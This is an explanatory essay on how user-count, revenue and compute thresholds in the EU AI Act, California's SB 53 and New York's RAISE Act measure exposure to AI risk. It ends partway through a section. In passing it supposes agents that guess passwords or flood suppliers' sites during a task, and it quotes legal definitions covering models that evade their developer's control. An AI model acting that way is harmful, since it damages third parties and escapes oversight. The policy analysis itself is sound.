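# User-count and revenue thresholds in AI laws as measures of exposure

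## What a legal threshold is and what exposure means

Several AI laws place extra duties on a developer once the number of users or annual revenue passes a fixed value. Under Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Developers have also begun to sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on other computers as well as answer questions. How much can a regulator learn about the risk from a company's agents by counting its customers or its income?

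A threshold is a rule that compares one measured quantity with a fixed value and puts extra duties on whoever exceeds it. The quantity can be risk itself, as in American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses this limit alongside the rules now emerging for AI, and defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. In theory, the paper favors similar limits for AI companies, but it acknowledges that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable.

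Lawmakers use proxies, quantities they measure in place of others that are harder to measure. The number of users is a proxy for how widely a model's effects spread, and revenue is a proxy for a company's resources.

### Hazard and exposure

The terms for the parts of risk come from disaster planning. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations glossary, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. *Exposure* (2017), from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), defines exposure as the situation of people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas. Planners can measure it by the number of people or the types of assets in an area. A river that floods is a hazard, and the houses on its plain are the exposure, so the same flood would harm nobody if the valley were empty.

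For AI, the hazard is the harm a system could do in a given use, and the exposure is how many people, systems and occasions that hazard can reach. The UN glossary also defines vulnerability, which is how badly a given flood hurts the people in its path. For AI, it is simpler to treat vulnerability as part of the hazard. The expected harm in a year is roughly the number of occasions, times the chance of harm on each occasion, times the size of the harm.

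A hypothetical example shows how exposure, failure rate and the size of each loss combine. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each hold 100 conversations a year, and one conversation in ten million causes harm costing $1,000. The expected result is ten harmful conversations and a loss of $10,000 a year. Now suppose an agent has 20 business customers who each start 5,000 tasks a year, and one task in ten thousand fails at a cost of $200,000. The expected number of failures is also ten, but the expected loss is $2 million. The chatbot has 50,000 times as many users as the agent has customers, but 1/200 of the expected loss. Exposure still matters a great deal, because if the agent's developer signs up 200 such customers instead of 20, the expected loss rises tenfold with no change in the software.

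So ranking two products by user count can give the right order if their hazards are similar, but the order can be badly wrong if they are not. The aviation limit avoids this problem because it is a rate per flight-hour, which a regulator can multiply by the hours flown. A regulator could infer very little about aircraft safety from a passenger count alone.

The American state laws are more about single catastrophes than about expected loss. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. For such events, the natural question is how likely at least one is. If each task independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 1 percent over 10,000 tasks and about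 63 percent over a million. The result is the same whether one customer or a thousand customers start those million tasks, so the number of accounts is the wrong measure of exposure here unless every account runs about the same number of tasks.

### Three jobs for one number

Much of the disagreement about whether a threshold is a good one comes from mixing up the jobs it might do. (The expert report that preceded SB 53 sorts thresholds another way, into four kinds according to what they measure.)

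One purpose of a threshold is to spare small firms. The findings in SB 53 state the aim of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from 100 million dollars to 500 million before passing it, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. This looks like a negotiation over who should bear the cost of compliance. Revenue suits the purpose well because companies already keep accounts, and a firm that takes in half a billion dollars a year can afford to write safety documents.

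A threshold can also select whom to examine. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe an "initial filter", an easily applied test that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Evaluations of each selected model then determine what precautions it needs. A filter may catch some harmless models without much harm, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary examination. But it has to work early, ideally before the model's release, and be hard to evade.

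A threshold can also signal that a danger has arisen, but only if the measured quantity changes when the danger does. Koessler and her co-authors assign this role mainly to capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do that would call for additional safety measures. Revenue is a poor signal of danger. If a model learns to break into corporate networks in March, its developer's revenue for the preceding calendar year is the same in April as it was in February. Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a price rise or a merger.

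The same number may therefore work well for the first job and badly for the third, so it is not in itself a flaw in SB 53 that its 500 million dollar revenue line has nothing to do with hazard. The law handles the third job separately, by requiring developers above the line to define their own capability thresholds and assess their models against them. A developer below the line has no such duty, however capable its model, and this is a weakness in the law. The legislature seems to have known this, since it conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

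### Training compute

All three laws use their counts alongside a second measure, training compute. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It does not measure how fast the operations are performed.

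The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip commonly used for training when they wrote, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

The link from compute to risk has several steps. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training objective, a pattern described by scaling laws. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people probably also use them more widely and rely on them more heavily. Each step is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. Better training methods also weaken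 the link over time, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The EU legislature was similarly cautious, describing compute in Recital 111 of the AI Act's preamble as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

The main reason to use training compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model has no users to count. The company that rents out the chips can also check the figure. In a comparison they describe as preliminary, the researchers Heim and Koessler judge that training compute correlates moderately with risk, while user numbers correlate strongly with some risks and weakly with others. They still see a use for combining user numbers with compute, so that regulators catch the most widely used models.

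The laws combine tests of compute and exposure in opposite ways. In California and New York, the full set of duties applies only to a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and only if it also meets the revenue threshold. The revenue test can therefore only take developers out of the heavier tier. In the EU, either route is enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many different tasks and to be built into many products) counts as posing systemic risk either because of its capabilities, which the Act presumes are sufficient above 10^25 operations, or because the Commission designates it individually. The number of business users is one criterion for designation, so it can bring in a model that the compute test missed. A revenue threshold set in the wrong place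 lets some dangerous developers escape the heavier duties, whereas the Commission can still designate a model on other grounds if the user threshold is wrong.

### What an agent changes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other computer systems. It may use the same model as a chatbot, but a chatbot's answer goes to the user, who can check it, ignore it or act on it. An agent's output can be a command, a payment or a change to a file, and it takes effect immediately unless someone has added a check first.

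Indirect exposure means being affected by a model's output or actions without using the model. For an agent, it can be by far the larger part of total exposure. Suppose a small retailer asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier of packaging. In one agent run (one task carried out by one agent from start to finish), the agent might query forty suppliers' websites, fill in their contact forms and log in to a trading platform. If it floods one of those sites with requests, or guesses a password to get past a login page, the loss falls on a supplier that never opened an account with the developer and may not know the agent exists. The developer's records would list only the retailer, as one registered business user.

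Chatbots also cause indirect exposure, for instance when a fraudster has one write letters to strangers. But a person has to act on the chatbot's output for the harm to occur, and the number of people using the chatbot bears at least some relation to the number who might do so. A user count also fits reasonably well with the harms considered in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues for the European Commission's research service. They define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and they worry about slanted or mistaken answers that shift opinion when millions of people read them. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". By contrast, an agent can have few users and a small chance of causing something very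 bad.

Heim and Koessler similarly write that more users mean more accidents and, to some extent, more misuse. But they say user numbers may not correlate with the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or with dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model.

That last group includes internal use, in which a developer runs its own model inside the company. An agent can do damage at this stage even though it has no registered users. A revenue threshold can still apply because revenue is measured for the company, not the model, so a developer that qualifies because of last year's sales has duties regarding a model it has not released. SB 53 requires such developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

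Lawmakers did consider agents. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. In the EU, Annex XIII lists a model's autonomy and access to tools as a criterion separate from the number of users, and according to the European Commission's guidance on agents, either factor can be decisive in a designation. However, the Annex gives a fixed value only for business users, not for autonomy or access to tools.

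### The three laws side by side

| Law | What is counted | Value | Who is counted | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Registered business users with access to a general-purpose AI model | At least 10,000 | Business users established in the EU | A presumption of high market impact, which the Commission weighs with other criteria. If it designates the model, the provider must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
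| California SB 53 | Annual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year | More than 500 million dollars | A frontier developer together with its affiliates | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments for new models, and report to the state on risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Annual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year | More than 500 million dollars | A frontier developer together with its affiliates | Largely the same duties as in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state and a share of the cost of oversight |

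The New York duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In both states, a frontier developer below the revenue line still has some lighter duties, including producing a basic transparency report for each new model and reporting critical safety incidents.

Neither state in the table restricts revenue to sales of AI, so a retailer or an oil company with enough revenue from its existing business would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a large enough model. The AI Act does not further define a registered business user, so it is unclear whether a firm with one account and ten thousand employees counts as one user or ten thousand.

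## 2022 to 2024: the EU writes a count of business users into the AI Act

The EU was already regulating companies by user count before it decided what to do about general-purpose AI models. In 2022 it adopted two laws for online platforms. One of them, the Digital Services Act, deals with illegal content and other risks to the public. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the Union, about a tenth of the population. People count as recipients even if they only read or watch content and have no account. Platforms must publish their figures every six months, and the Commission must designate any platform that reaches 45 million as very large. The platform must then assess the systemic risks of its service every year and pay for an independent audit.

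The Digital Markets Act is about market power. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control services, such as app stores and search engines, that other businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission presumes this if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and had either annual turnover in the Union of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one. A gatekeeper must also be an important gateway between businesses and customers, which the Commission presumes if the service has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users established in the Union. If the service reached both user numbers in each of the last three years, the Commission also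 presumes that the company's position is entrenched.

A business user in this law is someone who uses the platform to offer goods or services to end users. The figure of 10,000 therefore refers to sellers who depend on one company to reach their buyers.

### Where the AI Act's 10,000 came from

Annex XIII of the AI Act uses the same number of business users as the Digital Markets Act and also requires them to be established in the Union. A provider whose model passes the AI Act's compute threshold may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, and the Digital Markets Act gives companies that meet its gatekeeper thresholds a similar option in nearly the same words. The AI Act's drafters probably borrowed from the earlier law, but this is an inference from the similarity of the two texts, and the negotiating papers that discuss user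 counts do not confirm it.

The idea of counting users appears in October 2023, in a three-tier plan circulated by Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council, the body in which member states' governments negotiate EU laws. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement against the plan, describes the tiers. The first set transparency duties for all foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), the second added duties for very capable models as measured by compute, and the third covered widespread general-purpose systems, with thresholds for "registered business or retail users". The statement gives no figures for those thresholds and does not mention platform law. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, then drafted a reply for a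 meeting on 9 November, with four criteria and firm thresholds, according to *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP does not give the values. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university center that studies foundation models, described the talks as stalled, with Spain pushing for two tiers and France, Germany and Italy preferring "mandatory self-regulation".

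The Act the EU adopted in 2024 no longer had a separate tier for widely used systems, and the number of users had become one of several criteria for designating a model. The Commission therefore has to count the users of models rather than systems. A system such as a chatbot has customers with accounts, whereas the same model can run as a component inside hundreds of products sold by different companies.

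While the plan was still open, Google objected in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that it was unclear how to count a model's users, since third parties deploy the same model in many applications. It added that user numbers change over time and are unknown until after release. It also argued that a model with few users could have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks. Google conceded that the probability of harm from known risks might rise with the scale of deployment. It wanted the user tier dropped and had an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its points hold up.

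### How the Commission gets from a count to a designation

Article 51 contains both routes into the stricter category, by capabilities and by designation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows them together.

The first is for a model with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue for an exception in the notification, but if the Commission rejects its arguments, the model stays in the stricter category.

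The second way is an individual decision by the Commission that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the first kind. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

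In its decision, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. Points (a) to (e) cover the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and the results of capability tests, including the model's autonomy and tools. Point (f) is the market impact of the model's reach, which is presumed at 10,000 registered business users. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, with no threshold. A model with 30 million private accounts and 9,000 business accounts would therefore not trigger the presumption, although the Commission could still give the private accounts as much weight as it chose.

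When a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, well under the compute threshold, gains its 10,000th registered business user, very little happens legally. The provider does not have to tell anyone, because the two-week notification duty applies only to the first route. The number also does not have to appear in the technical file required by Annex XI, which covers items such as training compute and methods of distribution. If the Commission finds out, it can presume a high market impact under point (f). It must then consider the other six criteria and decide whether the overall impact is equivalent to that of a model with frontier capabilities. Even if it finds that it is, under Article 52(4) it "may designate" the model but does not have to. The platform laws, by contrast, require companies to disclose or notify their numbers and oblige the Commission to act on them.

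The provider can dispute the count, for instance by showing that many accounts are duplicates or belong to firms outside the EU. Since a presumption leaves room for contrary evidence, it can also accept the count and argue that the market impact is small because hardly anyone uses the accounts. But the Article 52(2) procedure for submitting arguments covers only models on the capability route. A provider facing designation for reach would have to rely on the general right in EU law to a hearing before an authority takes an adverse decision.

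A designated provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as a drop to 6,000 business customers. A claim that the Commission originally miscounted is not a new reason, so the provider would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts, normally within about two months.

### Reading the phrase closely

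The threshold in Annex XIII is "made available to at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union", and each part of that wording affects who is counted.

"Made available to" is wider than "used by". The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), does not define this exact phrase, but it defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. By analogy, a business that has access to a model counts even if it never uses it. The Digital Markets Act counts yearly active users, but the AI Act does not include the word "active" or specify a period, so it is uncertain whether the Commission should count the accounts open on a given date or every account since release, a total that can only rise.

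The word "registered" excludes anyone who obtains the model without an account. It is also unclear where a business has to register. A company that signs up with a software firm whose product runs on the model has registered with that firm, and the model's provider may never learn the company's name.

"Business user" is undefined too. If it has the same meaning as in the Digital Markets Act, a law firm that uses a model only for internal research would not count, because it does not use the model to sell anything to end users. That seems odd for a test of how widely businesses have adopted a model, and the ordinary meaning of the words would include the firm. It is less clear whether public hospitals and universities count. The Act's defined term "deployer" covers them, since it means anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for something other than a personal activity, but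 the drafters did not use it in the Annex.

The phrase "established in the Union" excludes foreign customers, even those whose use of the model affects people in Europe. A Texas company that used an agent to negotiate with 3,000 European suppliers would add nothing to the count. Article 2 does cover such cases, applying the Act to providers and deployers in other countries when someone uses the system's output in the Union. A French subsidiary of the Texas company would count because it is a separate legal person. It is less clear whether a branch office would.

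### A cloud marketplace and an open-weight release

A cloud marketplace is a catalog from which a cloud company's customers can switch on software, including AI models from other developers. Take a hypothetical cloud company with 60,000 business customers established in the EU. It lists a model, and 4,000 of those customers accept the model's terms of use. Over the next year, 2,500 of them send it at least one request. One of the 4,000 is an accounting software firm, which builds the model into a bookkeeping assistant for its own 12,000 business subscribers in the EU. (Assume that none of those subscribers also has an account with the cloud company.)

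| Who counts as a registered business user | Number | At least 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Every cloud customer that could switch the model on | 60,000 | Yes |
| Customers that accepted the model's terms | 4,000 | No |
| Customers that used it during the year | 2,500 | No |
| Customers that accepted the terms, plus the accounting firm's subscribers | 16,000 | Yes |

The first row fits the words "made available to" most literally, but under that reading almost any model would pass the threshold on the day a large marketplace listed it, so the test would measure the size of the marketplace rather than demand for the model. The second row seems a sensible compromise, but no language in the Annex singles it out, and it leaves out the accounting firm's subscribers, whose books the model handles. The third row is roughly what a test modeled on the Digital Markets Act would give, and it is the hardest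 to reconcile with "made available to". The developer may also be unable to fill in the table, because the cloud company and the accounting firm hold the customer records.

The count works even less well for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Suppose European firms download the files 40,000 times from a public website that requires no account. The developer has no registered business users, although thousands of companies may be running the model. If the site did require an account, the downloaders would have registered with the site, quite possibly as private individuals.

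Suppose three hosting companies offer the same open-weight model as a paid service and have 5,000, 4,000 and 2,000 business customers in the EU, or 11,000 in total. If 1,500 firms each buy from two of the hosts, there are only 9,500 distinct businesses, which is below the threshold. Each host knows only its own customer list, and the developer, which may have no contract with the hosts, knows none of them. To count the distinct businesses, the Commission would have to obtain all three lists and match the names. Experts advising the Commission have since proposed a method for counting users, but it does not change the wording of the Annex.

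### Can reach alone make a model systemic?

The European Commission has to apply the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach, or because of negative effects on such things as public health and safety. A model's reach can make the impact of a risk significant, but the risk must first come from high-impact capabilities.

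The preamble gives more weight to reach. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and with its reach. Recital 111 puts a model in the stricter category on the basis of either its capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the same sentence begins "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", so the recital supports both treating reach as a separate ground and treating capabilities as the source of the risk.

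On the narrow reading, a model without frontier-level capabilities cannot be a systemic-risk model, however many businesses use it. The definition is in an article, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a preamble is not binding and cannot justify a departure from the articles. Article 51 also gives the narrow reading some support. The Commission must find capabilities or an impact equivalent "to those set out in point (a)", but point (a) mentions only capabilities, so the comparison is always with a highly capable model. The user count would then help the Commission judge how much damage a capable model might do, and would help in borderline cases where capability tests are inconclusive.

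On the wide reading, a model's reach is enough for the Commission to designate it as presenting systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) is also binding text, and both its phrase "or an impact" and the presumption in point (f) of Annex XIII would add almost nothing if the Commission had to prove capabilities every time. Article 52(5) supports this reading, because when the Commission reassesses a model, it asks whether the model can still be considered to present systemic risks on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria, which include user numbers.

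Some of the Act's negotiators have endorsed something close to the wide reading. In March 2025, lawmakers wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, because they feared that the Commission's code of practice for AI companies would weaken the law. Fortune (2025) reports that they had helped refine the law's language, and Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules* lists among the signatories Carme Artigas, who had been responsible for digital policy and AI in the Spanish government. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) treats "size, impact and reach" under Annex XIII as a second basis for classifying a model, separate from capabilities. The letter is useful evidence of what some negotiators thought they had agreed, but they wrote it a year later, during a lobbying fight. Their quotation from recital 111 also begins just after the clause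 about systemic risks resulting from high capabilities.

The wide reading seems the better fit with Articles 51 and 52 taken together. But a designated provider must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a model purely for its reach, the provider could argue that the model has no such risks by definition. A cautious Commission would probably base a designation on both the user count and evidence about what the model can do.

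The dispute matters most for agents that have many business users but run on middling models. A company might, for example, sell an inexpensive bookkeeping agent of this kind to 50,000 small businesses. No single run is likely to cause a catastrophe, but a faulty update could send wrong payments from thousands of firms on the same morning. The model is outside the stricter tier on the narrow reading, but the Commission can bring it in on the wide one. A frontier model is in the stricter tier on either reading, even if an agent built on it has only 20 customers, provided the model is on the EU market.

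### What designation requires

Article 55 imposes the same duties however a model entered the category. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release and use. It must track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Its technical file must also describe the evaluations, the adversarial testing and, where relevant, the system architecture.

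None of these duties varies with the number of users, and neither does the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. The victim need not be a user, so the duties cover indirect exposure quite well, even though point (f), which helps decide who owes them, does not count it.

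Designation adds more duties for open-weight developers than for others. They are normally exempt from keeping the technical file and from supplying documentation to companies that build on their model, but they lose that exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The cybersecurity duty makes limited sense for them, since anyone can already copy the weights.

The duties also start late for a model that qualifies through its number of users. Suppose a developer sells an agent built on a model below 10^25 operations and gains 500 business accounts at the start of every month. The model reaches 10,000 accounts at the start of the twentieth month. By the end of that month, customers have held accounts for a combined 105,000 months (500 in the first month, 1,000 in the second, and so on), and the agent could have harmed them or their suppliers at any point in that time. The same duties would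 have applied to a model above the compute threshold from its first day on the market. The Commission can designate the smaller model earlier on the other criteria, but it cannot rely on the presumption until the twentieth month.

### The text and its use by late 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. Most of the changes, such as later deadlines and lighter paperwork for smaller firms, concern high-risk systems. The amendments leave Article 3(65), Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy still shows the figure of 10,000 registered business users. The Commission also keeps its power to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). It could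 therefore define a registered business user, or replace that unit with another, without a new law.

The Omnibus brought one user count from platform law into the AI Act. Under the new Article 75, the Commission's AI Office is the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. That law's threshold of 45 million users now helps determine which authority is in charge, but it does not add to the developer's obligations. The AI Office is also the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, where one company develops both the model and the system built on it. A company that sells an agent based on its own model will therefore often answer to the AI Office, however many customers it has.

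In July 2025, shortly before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission issued guidelines on complying with them. Foo wrote in a Reuters report, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, that the Commission defines systemic-risk models as those with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society. That description follows the capability route, and Foo does not mention business users.

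It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model for its reach. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so such a designation should appear there. If none does, that is only weak evidence that no model has passed 10,000 business users, because providers are not required to notify the Commission when a model passes that number.

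## 2025: how experts for the EU proposed to count a model's users

The AI Act sets a threshold for business users but gives no method for counting them. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts to work on this and other gaps in the rules for general-purpose models. Fifteen experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025, in close contact with the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) announced the resulting six studies that October. Five cover training compute, capabilities, safety benchmarks and how to classify new and modified models. The sixth, by Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy, Debora Nozza and Joaquin Vanschoren, covers a model's reach.

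The editors at the Joint Research Centre caution that the study's analysis and recommendations do not represent the position of the Commission or of the editors. Röttger and colleagues argue that the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account, but they do not address whether the Act allows it to demand the data their method needs. They also leave open whether a test based on reach is a good idea. Such a test would burden more companies and might draw attention away from the most capable models. Some governments might see a focus on bias as political, and the regulator would need staff who understand both kinds of risk.

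### Who counts as reached

The study defines direct interaction with a model as giving it an input to which it responds. Chatbot users do this, as do developers whose programs send the model requests and office workers who upload documents for analysis. The definition excludes indirect exposure, such as reading an AI-written article without knowing it, having email pass through an AI spam filter, or seeing an AI-generated picture in an advertisement. If indirect exposure were included, practically every internet user would be counted for every major model, and the measure would be useless to a regulator.

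Röttger and colleagues also leave out critical deployment contexts, which they call an alternative conception of reach, concerned with where and how people use a model. A model with few users can pose a systemic risk if it runs in infrastructure, healthcare or the financial system. Google's 2023 objection to counting users relied on this kind of case, so the study does not answer it. The study also excludes the effects of AI in general, such as job losses, because the Act regulates specific models. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who run a model on their own computers for personal use because they doubt there are enough such users to matter.

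The experts assume that nobody counting users knows what those users ask a model to do, so their metrics record only whether someone used it. A request for a recipe therefore counts the same as an instruction to move money between bank accounts.

### Bias across millions of users

The study's concern is bias, which has a tiny effect on each user but could add up across millions. In one example, a model argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, which might sway some users. Other examples are models that repeat gender stereotypes in stories, favor American cultural norms and serve other groups less well, or give misleading answers about climate change. None of this requires frontier capabilities, so a mediocre model with enough users would also be a concern.

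The authors compare bias with the dangers usually associated with the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Experts disagree about how likely and severe those dangers are. Because bias arises in ordinary, well-meaning use and those dangers depend more on misuse, regulators would need different methods to detect and reduce each.

The study does not measure how far a biased model has shifted anyone's opinion. It infers from how widely people use these models that such harm is already happening. Its claim that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes is convincing for a model that only answers questions, because opinions shift gradually and there is time to notice, but it is less convincing for agents. If thousands of companies run the same agent, an attacker who learns how to hijack one may be able to hijack them all on the same day. The claim is still true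 in a narrow sense, since the agent must also have a dangerous flaw, but wide use could make an otherwise contained failure very large.

### Requests, addresses and accounts

Most people use a model through an interface, such as a website or an app. For interfaces with registration, the experts would count the registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time T, preferably a month. They think N should be above one, so that a single try does not count, but low enough to include casual users. If N were five, a person who sent six requests in March would count as one user for that month, as would a person who sent 6,000, but a person who sent three would not count.

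For interfaces that do not require registration, the experts would count IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, using the same N and T. This is a little less accurate, because one person may connect from several addresses and be counted more than once. People in an office that shares one address would be counted as a single user.

Developers usually connect to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For API access, the study's metric is the number of users, identified by their accounts, who make more than N requests in the period. The authors prefer this to counting API keys, the credentials a program presents, because one user can create many keys and a key does not belong to a particular model. They also prefer it to counting requests, because one user can make many. Counting users makes sense for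 bias, since persuading one person a thousand times is different from persuading a thousand people. For agents, though, it leaves out the number of requests, which is the closest figure to the number of times something could go wrong.

Counting API accounts understates use because a single account may belong to a company whose own app has a million users. The experts say the shortfall is difficult to quantify and may at times be substantial. They propose that the company behind the app report its users as well. The study defines a "model provider" as anyone who makes a model available for others to use, whether or not they developed it. This would include cloud companies, app makers and employers that offer a model on an internal network. It would also cover open-weight models wherever a host serves them to others.

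Röttger and colleagues considered and rejected easier, public sources of data, such as how often people have downloaded a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, or how often newspapers mention it. These figures show popularity, but not how many people in the EU use the model in a given month, or when that number falls. Downloads also can't be used to assess closed models, and companies could easily inflate the number of mentions on social media.

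Surveys are hard to use because the Act classifies models, and while many people know that they use ChatGPT, few know which version of which model is answering them. A regulator would also have to survey a large, representative sample often, perhaps every month, which would be expensive.

The experts reject both revenue and number of employees as criteria for which providers should have to report, because even a small company may serve many users. The same objection applies to any law that treats revenue as a measure of exposure.

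### A worked count

A hypothetical model's users are all in the EU and all send more than N requests a month. The developer's own app has 400,000 users, and another 3,000 accounts use the API. Fifty of the API accounts belong to companies whose products run on the model and have 2 million users in total.

| What the regulator counts | Total |
|---|---|
| App users and API accounts | 403,000 |
| App users, API accounts and users of the 50 products | 2,403,000 |
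| The same, after one existing API account starts 10,000 agents | 2,403,000 |

Including users of the 50 products makes the total almost six times as large. If the threshold were a million users, the model would exceed it only if the companies that make those products reported their figures. The products average 40,000 users each, so a reporting requirement that began at a few thousand users would cover them.

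But the result depends on how users are spread across firms. Suppose 2,000 of the API accounts belonged to small software firms with 1,000 users each. Their products would still have 2 million users in total, but if only firms with at least 5,000 users had to report, none of these would, and the regulator's total would fall back to 403,000. The authors expect a small number of providers to serve most users, in which case the undercount would be small. But they acknowledge there is very little public information about this, especially for the EU.

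The method can also count people twice, because the same person may use a model through two providers, or through both the app and the API of one provider. A company that runs a product on the API also counts as an account, in addition to the people who use its product. In the example, this last kind of double counting adds only 50 to the total. Overlap between providers could add far more. If all 400,000 app users also used one of the 50 products, there would really be about 2 million users and the regulator's total would be about 20 percent too high, an error that would matter only for a model close to the threshold. Röttger and colleagues think the overall effect is probably negligible, but they offer no data.

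The last row of the table shows the problem with agents. Suppose a logistics firm has one of the 3,000 accounts and goes from running one agent to 10,000, each sending 200 requests a day. The firm then makes 60 million requests in a 30-day month but still counts as one user. Changing N does not help, because a single agent can pass any value low enough to include casual human users.

The IP address method can lead to the opposite mistake. If the same 10,000 agents visited a free chatbot that requires no account, each from its own address, they could add 10,000 users to the count for that chatbot's model, even though one firm runs them all.

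### Thousands, millions and 10,000

Under the proposal, a provider with enough users would send the regulator a monthly file with one line for each general-purpose model it offers. The file would have three columns, for registered interface users, IP addresses and API users. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all providers and compare the total with a second, much higher threshold, called the trigger.

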